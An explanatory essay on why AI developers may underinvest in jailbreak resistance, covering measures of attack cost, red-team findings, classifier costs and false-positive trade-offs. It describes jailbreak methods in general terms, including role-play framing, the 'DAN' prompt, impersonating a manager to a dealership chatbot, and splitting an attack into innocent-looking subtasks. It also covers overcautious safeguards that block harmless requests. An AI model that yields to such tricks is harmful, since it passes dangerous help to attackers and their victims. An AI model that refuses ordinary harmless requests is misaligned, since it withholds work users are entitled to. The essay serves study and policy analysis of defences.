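# Incentives for AI developers to invest in jailbreak resistance

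## Jailbreaks, safeguards and who bears the cost of failure

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce something its safeguards are meant to block. The companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, train them to refuse requests for help with crimes, cyberattacks or weapons, and add further safeguards around them. Users have found ways past these safeguards for as long as the chatbots have existed. A model's jailbreak resistance is the time, skill and money needed to do so, and it depends largely on how much the developer chooses to spend. The developer pays for that work, but much of the harm from a failure falls on people who have never dealt with the company.

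One harmless example of the method involved a ChatGPT-based assistant on the website of a car dealership in Watsonville, California. According to The Decoder's *People buy brand-new Chevrolets for $1 from a ChatGPT chatbot*, a visitor named Colin Fraser got the price of a Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300 by pretending to be a manager and telling the bot what deal to offer. Another visitor got it to accept $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe and to describe the offer as legally binding, though Futurism pointed out that it was not. Neither visitor broke into a computer or wrote any code. A language model receives its instructions and all other input as text, so a false story in that text can be enough to change its output.

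Here the story got round a car dealer's interests. Jailbreaks in the full sense use the same kind of trick against the developer's own rules. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) recalls an early one, in which the user asked the model to play a grandmother telling a story about making an illegal drug. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) gives the general pattern: the attacker wraps a forbidden request in additional text that tricks the system into answering it. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

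### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests. The best-known early universal jailbreak was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a block of text that users of the first ChatGPT could add to almost any question, whether about hacking, chemical weapons or sexual content.

The difference between a universal jailbreak and a trick that works once matters because serious harm usually takes more than one answer. Someone trying to carry out a complicated attack will have many follow-up questions, and a trick that works once leaves them stuck at the second. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests the safeguards of leading models, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a user can rely on to repeatedly get accurate, harmful information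 out of a model.

Jailbreaks vary so much in scope and severity that knowing a model has been jailbroken reveals little about the danger. Researchers also differ on what makes a jailbreak "universal". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one field of misuse, such as explosives or cyberattacks, even if it is useless in every other field. CNAS uses the term for a technique that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. At the mild end, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes "minor" jailbreaks, which get past a filter but reach only material that the company was blocking as a precaution.

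### Layers of safeguards

"Safeguards" covers all the measures against misuse of a model. Most large developers combine several.

- **Refusal training.** The developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests.
- **Classifiers.** These are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful.
- **Monitoring.** The developer searches records of past use for patterns of abuse, and can close the accounts responsible.
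- **Limits on access.** The developer restricts who can use a model in the first place. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than its sibling Fable 5, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Developers use several safeguards at once because each can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach, known as defence in depth, to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against an infection. None works every time, but together they stop much more than any one alone. The comparison holds only to the extent that the layers fail independently. If the same way of disguising a request works on both the model and the classifier, the second layer adds little.

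Classifiers also block harmless requests, and developers accept some of these false positives on purpose. Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop requests that are probably innocent but look somewhat like dangerous ones, a buffer it calls a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones, such as a programmer's request for help fixing a bug.

Developers have to keep spending on jailbreak resistance after a model goes on sale. AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists "maintenance safeguards", which are meant to keep other measures effective as new jailbreaks appear. This spending can make attacks harder but can't prevent all of them. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, similarly found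 in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. In May 2026, GAO tested four leading chatbots, and its investigators got detailed bombing plans out of popular models in less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

Developers that release open-weight models give up most of that choice, because anyone can download and alter the model's files and the developer cannot enforce safeguards on them. According to AI Frontiers, after Meta released Llama 2 this way in 2023, researchers spent $200 to remove its safety training, and the model kept its general abilities.

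### Who is involved

The developer trains the model and sells access to it. Many of the buyers are companies that build their own products on it. One of them, a startup called Fullpath, supplies chatbots to hundreds of car dealers, including the one in Watsonville. In that case two businesses, Fullpath and the dealer, stood between the developer and the user. Nearly all users are harmless, and they are the ones who run into false positives.

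Developers cannot simply lock attackers out, because attackers are users too. Timm and colleagues point to lone individuals who planned shootings and bombings with the help of models, as well as terrorist groups and states. Some attackers run businesses. In *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, Mascellino (2026) reported on a Russian-speaking seller who had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models.

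Some victims never dealt with the developer. They did not choose the model or sign a contract with anyone who sells it, and they may never learn that an attacker used it against them.

### Why self-interest may fall short

Three kinds of market failure can lead AI developers to spend too little on safety. One is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. For example, a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, but neither the factory nor its customers pay for that harm, so the price of the goods leaves it out. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, makes the same comparison for insecure computers, citing the economist Hal Varian. He observed that computer owners might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their disk, but few would pay $20 to stop one from using their machine to attack a company's website. Many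 viruses of the time did the latter and left the disk alone. Bengio and colleagues apply the reasoning to AI with the case of fake intimate images, where the person depicted suffers psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts.

Hidden quality is a separate problem, and it arises even when the buyer would be the one to suffer. Anderson and Moore explain it with the economist George Akerlof's used-car market. Suppose a town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are good. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market and the price drops towards $1,000. Good cars go unsold even though some people would gladly pay for one.

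A company choosing between two AI models can quickly compare their price and speed, but it cannot easily tell which would hold out longer against a skilled attacker. Developers know more because they see the results of their own internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this information stays inside the company. *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, argues that a company that reports misuse of its product risks its valuation and reputation, while competitors that stay silent avoid that risk. If that is right, the companies with the most to disclose have a reason not to, which leaves buyers uninformed.

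Free riding means benefiting from other people's efforts without contributing, as when a parent skips a child's vaccination because enough other children have had theirs. AI developers have an incentive to free ride on safeguard research, since they can use methods their rivals publish without paying to develop them. Yet some developers do not even use the published methods. Timm and colleagues found that publicly described methods, already in use at other companies, could have prevented the weaknesses in the worst-defended models. Low priority explains this better than lack of knowledge does.

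The problem is worse when one party's neglect undoes the work of the rest. Anderson and Moore imagine a medieval city where each family guards its own stretch of the wall, so in a siege the city is only as safe as the laziest family makes it. Attackers can likewise choose the model that is easiest to break. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking a model varied by more than a hundredfold, so a careful developer may spend heavily on safeguards and attackers may simply use another model. AI Frontiers makes this argument about open-weight models in particular, because once a single unsafe one has been copied around the world, other developers have less reason to make theirs safe.

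Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks scores a jailbreak partly by what the attacker gains beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021 would have counted as severe. The same output today would score zero, because every security scanner can find the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure added danger, but it also means that a developer's own failures matter less as its rivals' models become more capable and stay easy to break. However, an attacker who needs the most capable model cannot get equal help elsewhere, so defending that model still has value for as long as its lead lasts.

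### The question, and two kinds of victim

Society would want a developer to keep spending on jailbreak resistance until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm, counting harm to anyone and treating the nuisance to innocent users as a cost. A developer that considers only its own accounts will stop when another dollar saves the company less than a dollar. The gap between these two points depends on the developer's share of the loss, which is the fraction of the expected harm from jailbreaks that it ends up paying for. It may pay through lost customers or court judgments, or by complying with a government order, as when Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks in June 2026 after US officials reacted to a reported jailbreak.

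A developer's incentive to invest in jailbreak resistance is likely to depend on who is harmed. Some failures harm the developer's own customers and users. *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that in January 2024 the parcel company DPD's chatbot called itself useless and DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* (Hinojosa) describes a small British business whose chatbot, after an hour of persuasion, issued a code for 80% off an order worth thousands of pounds. The business cancelled the order. In cases like these, the injured company knows what happened and which supplier to blame, so it can complain, pay less or leave.

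That gives the developer a reason to care, though perhaps not a sufficient one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model in which a provider first decides how much to invest in making its AI model safe, then bargains over fees with several client firms. The clients can add safety work of their own before they compete for customers. Accidents cost only the clients, but a safer AI model is worth more to them, so the provider can charge more for it. But the clients keep part of that extra value, while the provider has paid for all of its own safety work, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancellation, but not catastrophes.

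Outsiders harmed by a jailbreak lack even this imperfect way to make the developer bear some of the loss. In an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers jailbroke Claude by splitting their operation into small tasks that each looked innocent, and the model then made thousands of requests, often several per second. The targets of such an attack have no subscription to cancel or fee to renegotiate, and neither does anyone hurt by a weapon that a model helped to build. Paying customers may even push developers toward weaker safeguards, because they experience the false positives but not the harm to strangers. Making the developer bear any of that harm will usually take something beyond the ordinary sale of its product.

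To judge whether a developer has reason enough to spend what is needed, one can take four questions in order:

1. How hard is the model to break?
2. What does a stronger defence cost the developer, including the customers it annoys?
3. How large is the harm when the defence fails, and who bears it?
4. Which pressures, from customers, public opinion, courts, insurers or regulators, make the developer bear more of it?

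## Measuring resistance by what an attack costs

The most common measure of jailbreak resistance is the attack success rate. Testers send a model a set of harmful requests, allow a fixed number of tries at each, and report the share the model complied with. The test is cheap, other laboratories can repeat it, and it produces a single number for comparing models. But it doesn't measure how much effort the attacker needed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that receive the same request for an article defaming someone famous. The first writes it at once. The second refuses nine times and complies on the tenth try. With ten tries allowed, both models score 100%, though the second took ten times as much effort to break.

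The number of tries can also make the same model look safe or unsafe. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. A tester who tries each request once will correctly report a success rate of 1%, while one who tries each request 100 times will correctly report 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. *Fair ASR* (2026), a study of how researchers compare attacks, points out that shared test questions and graders do not solve this problem, because many evaluations still let each attack keep its own search settings.

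One remedy is to publish results for a range of budgets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, does this for attackers who adjust their approach over a conversation. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Another is to calculate the effort needed for each success. *TRACE* (2026) divides the attacker's average effort per request by the success rate, so an attack that uses 10 tries per request and works on 20% of requests takes 50 tries per successful jailbreak. If the same attack takes 2 tries per success on a model without defences, the safeguards have multiplied the effort by 25.

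### Computing power, expert hours and dollars

The number of tries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because one kind of attack can use far more computing per try than another. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure computing instead. For each limit on tries, they calculate the share of requests on which the attack succeeds and the average computing it uses per request. They plot the two against each other as a risk-compute curve, which shows how much computing an attacker needs to succeed on half the requests.

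These curves can cross. The researchers compared a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had extra safety training. Under one attack, the original model resisted better at low budgets and the safety-trained version resisted better at high ones, so a test at a single budget could have favoured either. The curves also differ by subject. In the safety-trained version, the computing needed for attacks to succeed on half the requests differed about fivefold between harassment and cybercrime, and the extra training had made help with cybercrime easier to extract with a given amount of computing.

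Computing power is a good measure for automated attacks on models that researchers can run themselves. It captures little of the human skill an attack takes, and it is a poor measure when attackers copy existing jailbreaks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that a jailbreak looked up in a ready-made list would count as needing no computation, however much work went into finding it. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested only small models, without the classifiers and monitoring used with commercial ones.

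The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts expert hours instead. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the time AISI specialists needed to develop a universal jailbreak that elicits forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. This measure covers the whole system and reflects the attackers' inventiveness, which a measure of computing power leaves out. It also depends on who is attacking and what they already know. Davies, who presented some of the results, called it "a pretty rough metric".

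A cost in dollars is easier to compare with what an attacker might gain. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random combinations of known techniques against each of four leading models and calculated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but a rare combination might still work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore gives only an estimated minimum cost for those two models, of more than $14,000.

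These prices are for an attacker who has the researchers' toolkit but no particular skill. When experts chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 out of 1,000 in the random search. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to a model's refusals. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

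### What AISI's experts found

AISI's best-known comparison involves two leading models released six months apart. Its experts tried to get each model to help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The earlier model took them 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak, about a fortyfold increase in effort. AISI does not name the two models, and the increase may partly reflect a difference between companies. Despite the stronger safeguards, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

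Davies reported in December 2025 that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Open-weight models were roughly 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

OpenAI reported that AISI's experts spent six hours in 2026 developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak elicited forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

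AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI made fixes between them. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reported that four private red-teaming firms had found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. Astra's card lists no AISI test of the model's safeguards, so there is no comparable figure in hours.

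AISI's test of GPT-5.6 involved very different attackers from the test by Timm and colleagues, who found no universal jailbreak, so the results conflict less than they seem to. AISI's experts could see the reasoning of the system that monitored the model, the exact wording of its policies, and immediate feedback on what it had blocked. Real attackers have none of this, and neither did Timm and colleagues, who used fixed attacks and ran them after OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks AISI reported. A model that is hard for an amateur to break can therefore still take a well-equipped expert only an afternoon.

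### Why resistance seems to follow investment

Models don't seem to become much more resistant to jailbreaks just by becoming more capable, so developers probably can't rely on each new generation to improve resistance without further investment. AISI used results from a public competition in which people attacked a range of models, and compared the models' resistance with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. More capable models did slightly better on average, but far less than forty times better. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that go into developing, testing and deploying them.

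The gap between five hours and 10 minutes on a single model is better evidence than the correlation. The model was equally capable in both tests, so capability cannot explain the difference. The protection differed, because developers often build monitoring for one kind of misuse and leave others less well covered. But the subject matter may also explain part of the gap. AISI notes that subjects with few innocent uses are easier to defend, because the developer can block more without hindering ordinary users.

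OpenAI's recent models provide another test because the company has described where it directed its work. For GPT-5.6, it concentrated on the safeguards around the model, and for Astra, it invested further in the model itself. Its tests of the models without outside safeguards fit that account. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.5 refused 57% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, a difference well within the margin of error, while Astra refused 91.5%. Astra's greater capability might explain some of that increase, but GPT-6 Luna, a model built for speed and low cost, refused 87.5%.

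Those figures probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the test from attacks designed to defeat its older models, so it expected those models to do badly. It also warns that Luna's scores may partly reflect refusing too often. Even so, the large jump came when the company worked on that layer.

Training a model for other purposes can even reduce its resistance. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the model Tulu 3 at successive stages of training. After the stage in which it learned from example answers, a cheap attack succeeded on half the requests within ten tries. After two more stages, the same attack succeeded on 90%. A developer that improves its product without continuing to work on safeguards may make it easier to jailbreak.

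AISI and OpenAI report attack times and refusal rates alongside descriptions of effort, but not what the developers spent, so we can't tell how much it would cost to make an attack take an hour longer. The evidence is still good enough to treat a developer's low resistance as largely its own choice, particularly when competitors do much better.

### One gap is enough

A developer has to protect against every way of asking for every kind of dangerous help, while an attacker needs only one way that works. AISI found gaps even in well-defended subjects, where some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Closing one gap may leave the others open. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor and found that expert-guided attacks produced no universal jailbreaks in biology, down from ten, but as many as before or more in the other four fields.

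The testing of GPT-5.6 gives some idea of the imbalance. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one AI chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round, often in hours. AISI had inside access and years of practice, so its results are not a fair measure of what an ordinary attacker would achieve, but they show that universal jailbreaks remained after a very large search by the developer.

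The search was still worthwhile. The best universal jailbreak it found barely affected the model's ability. With no safeguards blocking it, the model completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks when jailbroken and 83.6% when not. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10% of tasks, then on none after OpenAI made changes.

### Reuse, patches and bans

Finding a jailbreak takes work, but using it again costs almost nothing. In economic terms the search is a fixed cost, which users can share. If finding a jailbreak costs *F*, each use costs *v*, and *n* people use it once each, then

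cost per use = *F* / *n* + *v*

Suppose an expert's time is worth $200 an hour and each user pays $5 in fees for access to the model. Using AISI's two search times, the cost per use would be:

| | One user | A thousand users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes to find | $38 | $5.03 |
| 7 hours to find | $1,405 | $6.40 |
| 7 hours to find, blocked after 100 uses | $1,405 | $19 |

The better-defended model costs about 37 times as much to misuse for someone working alone, but only about a quarter more for a thousand people sharing a jailbreak. So a fortyfold increase in the expert hours needed to find a jailbreak may do a lot to stop lone attackers but very little to stop a community that trades jailbreaks, unless the developer also limits sharing.

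Patches limit how many times a jailbreak can be used. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. In the last row of the table, the thousand users need ten jailbreaks instead of one, which triples the price. In the formula, halving the number of uses before a patch has the same effect on the price as doubling the cost of the search. A developer can therefore partly make up for a weaker defence by responding faster.

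Sharing a jailbreak also makes it easier for the developer to discover. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, and so adapted the underlying ideas instead. A jailbreak kept private lasts longer, but fewer people share its cost. Blocking a jailbreak offers less protection if a small change makes it work again. If each repair in the example took one hour instead of seven, the price would fall from $19 to $8.20. AISI expected to find more jailbreaks similar to those already blocked, which suggests that cheap repairs are a realistic possibility.

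Account bans add a cost that each user must pay separately, even when many people share a jailbreak. If every user had to buy a $20 replacement account, each of the thousand people sharing the seven-hour jailbreak would pay $26.40 rather than $6.40. OpenAI suspends or bans accounts in serious cases, but calls this a coarse tool because its systems may also flag legitimate security work. Patches and bans don't work for open-weight models, which run on computers the developer doesn't control.

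### Why many weaknesses go unexploited

If attackers need only one gap, and gaps are common, why isn't there far more harm? Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, researchers at Microsoft, asked this about internet users in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Many people choose weak passwords and ignore security advice, yet most come to no harm in a given year. They argue that criminals who attack people in large numbers have to make a profit on average. A thief can easily rob someone whose bank password is their dog's name if the thief knows the name. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the thief could steal from the few accounts those names would open.

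By the same argument, a working AI jailbreak does not necessarily lead to an attack. Someone planning a fraud still has to find victims and collect the money. Serious attacks also tend to need many answers, which is why OpenAI, in its biological threat model, treats a single slip past one safeguard as a limited concern. Ehghaghi and colleagues similarly conclude that defenders may not need perfect safeguards if they can make an attack cost more than it is worth. In the example above, a fraud that brings in $500 would easily justify a shared jailbreak at $6.40 but not a private one at $1,405.

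That last figure shows a limit of the comparison with passwords. Florêncio and Herley's thief has to learn a new name for every victim, whereas a universal jailbreak works repeatedly without new research. Their argument also assumes that attackers want a profit. A terrorist or a state may accept a large loss for a single success, and may consider even $14,000 a minor expense. The argument gives a developer some reason to expect less everyday crime than the number of jailbreaks would suggest, but little reassurance about the rare attacks that could do the most damage.

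### How attack and defence scale

Attackers and defenders can both buy more computing power, but they may not benefit equally. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared versions of one model family, the largest about 15 times the size of the smallest. Breaking the largest took 20 times as much computing as breaking the smallest with a computing-intensive attack, but only 2.8 times as much with a lighter one. After ten tries, the lighter attack succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model and 99% of requests to the smallest. Much of the twentyfold increase is because a larger model takes more computing to run, and the intensive attack runs it many times. Earlier studies that they cite, including one by Howe and colleagues (2025), found that using more computing on an attack improves it predictably, while making a model larger doesn't consistently make it more robust.

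More computing does not always help the attacker. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a small model and tried them on a larger one, success rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15%. The 63% in the earlier calculation rests on the assumption that each try is equally likely to succeed, but real attackers can run out of promising tries well before reaching that rate.

These experiments compare attackers with defenders who only build larger models. They do not test developers that spend computing power on safeguards, as the better-defended companies do. The record of those companies is more encouraging, but attackers are improving too. Davies said his team had come up with more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress, and in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automation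 could make expert hours a less useful measure, because a search that once took a specialist a day may come to need mainly computing power.

A developer's spending on resistance therefore mainly buys time, which AISI considers valuable in itself. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall quickly, so dangerous abilities will eventually reach models with weak safeguards or none. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay that point, giving defenders an "adaptation buffer" in which to repair software, strengthen rules and prepare for attacks that will later become cheap.

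## What resistance costs the developer

A developer that invests in jailbreak resistance pays for researchers, outside testers and extra computing power. It may also lose money when safeguards delay launches, block harmless requests, or involve data storage or identity checks that customers object to. The best public figures come from Anthropic, which has published two technical papers on its classifiers and several accounts of the compromises it made with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has reasons to present its safeguards as both strong and affordable, so it matters exactly what it measured.

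### Computing power

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train classifiers from a written list of rules. The rules allow some topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbid others, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes many sample requests and answers of both kinds, some disguised with known jailbreak techniques, and the classifiers learn from these. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Both run alongside the main model, so every request costs more to answer.

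The paper reports strong resistance to human attackers for one system and low overhead for another. The first was a prototype. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. It needed 23.7% more computing than the model alone and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. This version covered only chemical weapons and was tested only against automated attacks, of which it stopped 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone. When the researchers applied the same method to the prototype's wider rules, which also cover biological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

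A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested their own version of the older design against a new one:

| | First paper, 2025 | Older design, tested again | New design, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for the classifiers | 23.7% on top of the model's own | 100 (baseline) | 3.5 |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 points added | 0.073% | 0.050% |
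| Red-teaming | 4,720 hours, on the prototype | 695,000 attempts | 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | Four | None |

Most of the saving comes from first running a check that needs little computing. As a language model writes, it produces internal numbers that partly reflect what the text is about. A linear probe, a very simple calculation on those numbers, can estimate whether the exchange is harmful with almost no extra computing. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a full classifier. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses a little more computing but doesn't by itself lead to a refusal.

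The new design used about one twenty-ninth of the computing of the older one. The paper's own figure, a fortyfold saving, is relative to an intermediate design that used more computing than either. If the older design still added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the two papers measured different versions guarding different models. In the second paper's own test, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the older design to 0.05% with the new one. The paper compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the drop look larger.

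The new design probably also gave better protection, though the evidence for this is weaker. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design and one in the new design, in less than a third as many attempts. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would be expected to turn up about four, with a 12% chance of one or none. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

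So the computing needed for roughly the same protection, or better, fell by more than 95% in a year. Meanwhile, developers have come to need stronger protection. CNAS notes that AISI's automated attack appeared only a month after the second paper, and argues that defenders facing attacks this strong often have to block harmless requests as well.

### Staff, testers and delay

Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. It did not say how many people were in the group. If the group grew from 50 people to 100, at an assumed $500,000 each, the increase would cost $25 million a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, so it could easily afford the salaries. The people are probably harder to spare,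 because a researcher who moves to safeguards stops improving the product, perhaps while a rival is catching up.

Outside testers cost little by comparison. The bounty programme for the 2025 prototype offered up to $15,000 for a report, and Sharma and colleagues paid a total of $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work. Testers earn bounties mainly for successful attacks, so a strong defence lowers the total. Paying every tester the $200 an hour assumed earlier for an expert would have cost about $940,000. Automated attacks can cost more than human ones. OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours of searching on GPT-5.6 would cost $2.1 million at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

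Delaying a launch can be far more expensive, but developers can avoid the delay by accepting false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released the model with almost all biology questions blocked because a more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer. Anthropic finished that classifier in August, two months after the launch, and the new version intervened in about 85% fewer biology requests. In the meantime, the company could sell the model to everyone else, while biologists and people with medical questions got a weaker one.

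### Two settings of the threshold

A classifier scores each exchange for how harmful it looks and blocks those above a threshold. The developer widens the safety margin by lowering that threshold. Because nearly all requests are harmless, even a small error rate on them means many are wrongly blocked.

A hypothetical developer handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. With a loose setting, its classifier catches 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. With a strict setting, it catches 99 and wrongly blocks 2%. The rates of wrongful blocking are close to the 0.05% and 1.74% in Anthropic's papers, but the catch rates are invented. In this example, one wrongly blocked request in a thousand makes a subscriber cancel, and each cancellation costs the developer $200 in future profit.

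| Each day | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 500 | 20,000 |
| Subscribers lost | 0.5 | 20 |
| Profit lost | $100 | $4,000 |

Each day, the strict setting stops nine more harmful requests than the loose one and costs $3,900 more, or about $433 for each additional request stopped. It is worth choosing for the developer only if a missed harmful request would cost the company more than that on average. Only about one in 200 requests blocked by the strict setting is harmful, compared with about one in seven for the loose setting.

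If the model costs one cent per request to run, the developer spends $10,000 a day on computing. Classifiers as expensive as those of 2025 would add $2,370 a day, while the new design, at its estimated 0.8%, would add $80. At the strict setting, false positives would then cost $4,000 a day, 50 times as much as running the classifier. With ten times as many requests, the developer would lose $40,000 a day to false positives, but its spending on research and red-teaming need not rise, because it could use the same classifier and research team.

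The result depends heavily on how often a wrongly blocked request leads to a cancellation. If only one in 10,000 did, each extra catch would cost $43. The example understates the benefit of the strict setting against a persistent attacker. Someone who tries ten times, with an independent chance of success each time, would get through the loose setting 65% of the time and the strict one about 10%.

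Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, such as an increase of no more than 0.5 percentage points on one set of ordinary conversations. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. A developer that works this way can have only as much protection as its users' tolerance for false positives allows.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic accepted many more false positives with Fable 5. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to plainly benign ones such as debugging. The two middle groups cover work that can help attackers or defenders. Anthropic blocked the riskier of these, which includes the penetration tests that security firms run on clients' systems with permission. It also blocked a large fraction of the less risky group as a safety margin, wider than for any earlier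 model.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests the company was right to stop, and one session can contain many requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It is still a much larger intrusion than the 0.05% in the January paper. The company reduced the effect on users by passing blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they got a weaker answer instead of none.

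Some of the interventions were hard to defend. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

Safeguards can also make a model look worse next to its rivals. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced two versions of one model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 55.8%. Since the underlying model is the same, the safeguards probably account for most of the gap. Buyers compare models on such scores, so a developer may lose sales even among people who never see a refusal.

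Better classifiers can solve only some of these problems. More training can correct a classifier that mistakenly blocks "What is protein?" But a security tester and a criminal may send the same request for code that exploits a software flaw, and no classifier can distinguish them from the text alone. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut cybersecurity interventions in its coding tool by about 60% per session, partly by making the classifiers more precise and partly by deciding to let users search for software flaws. The second change reduced refusals by making the safeguards less cautious. A developer has to find out who its users are to serve the professionals who are still blocked without also serving criminals.

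### Data retention and identity checks

A developer has to keep and compare records to spot an attack split into innocent-looking pieces across many sessions and accounts. Anthropic therefore required 30-day storage of all Fable 5 prompts and responses. This affected organisations with agreements that the company would store nothing, including banks, hospitals and law firms with strict duties of confidentiality. It changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose data Anthropic already kept, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*.

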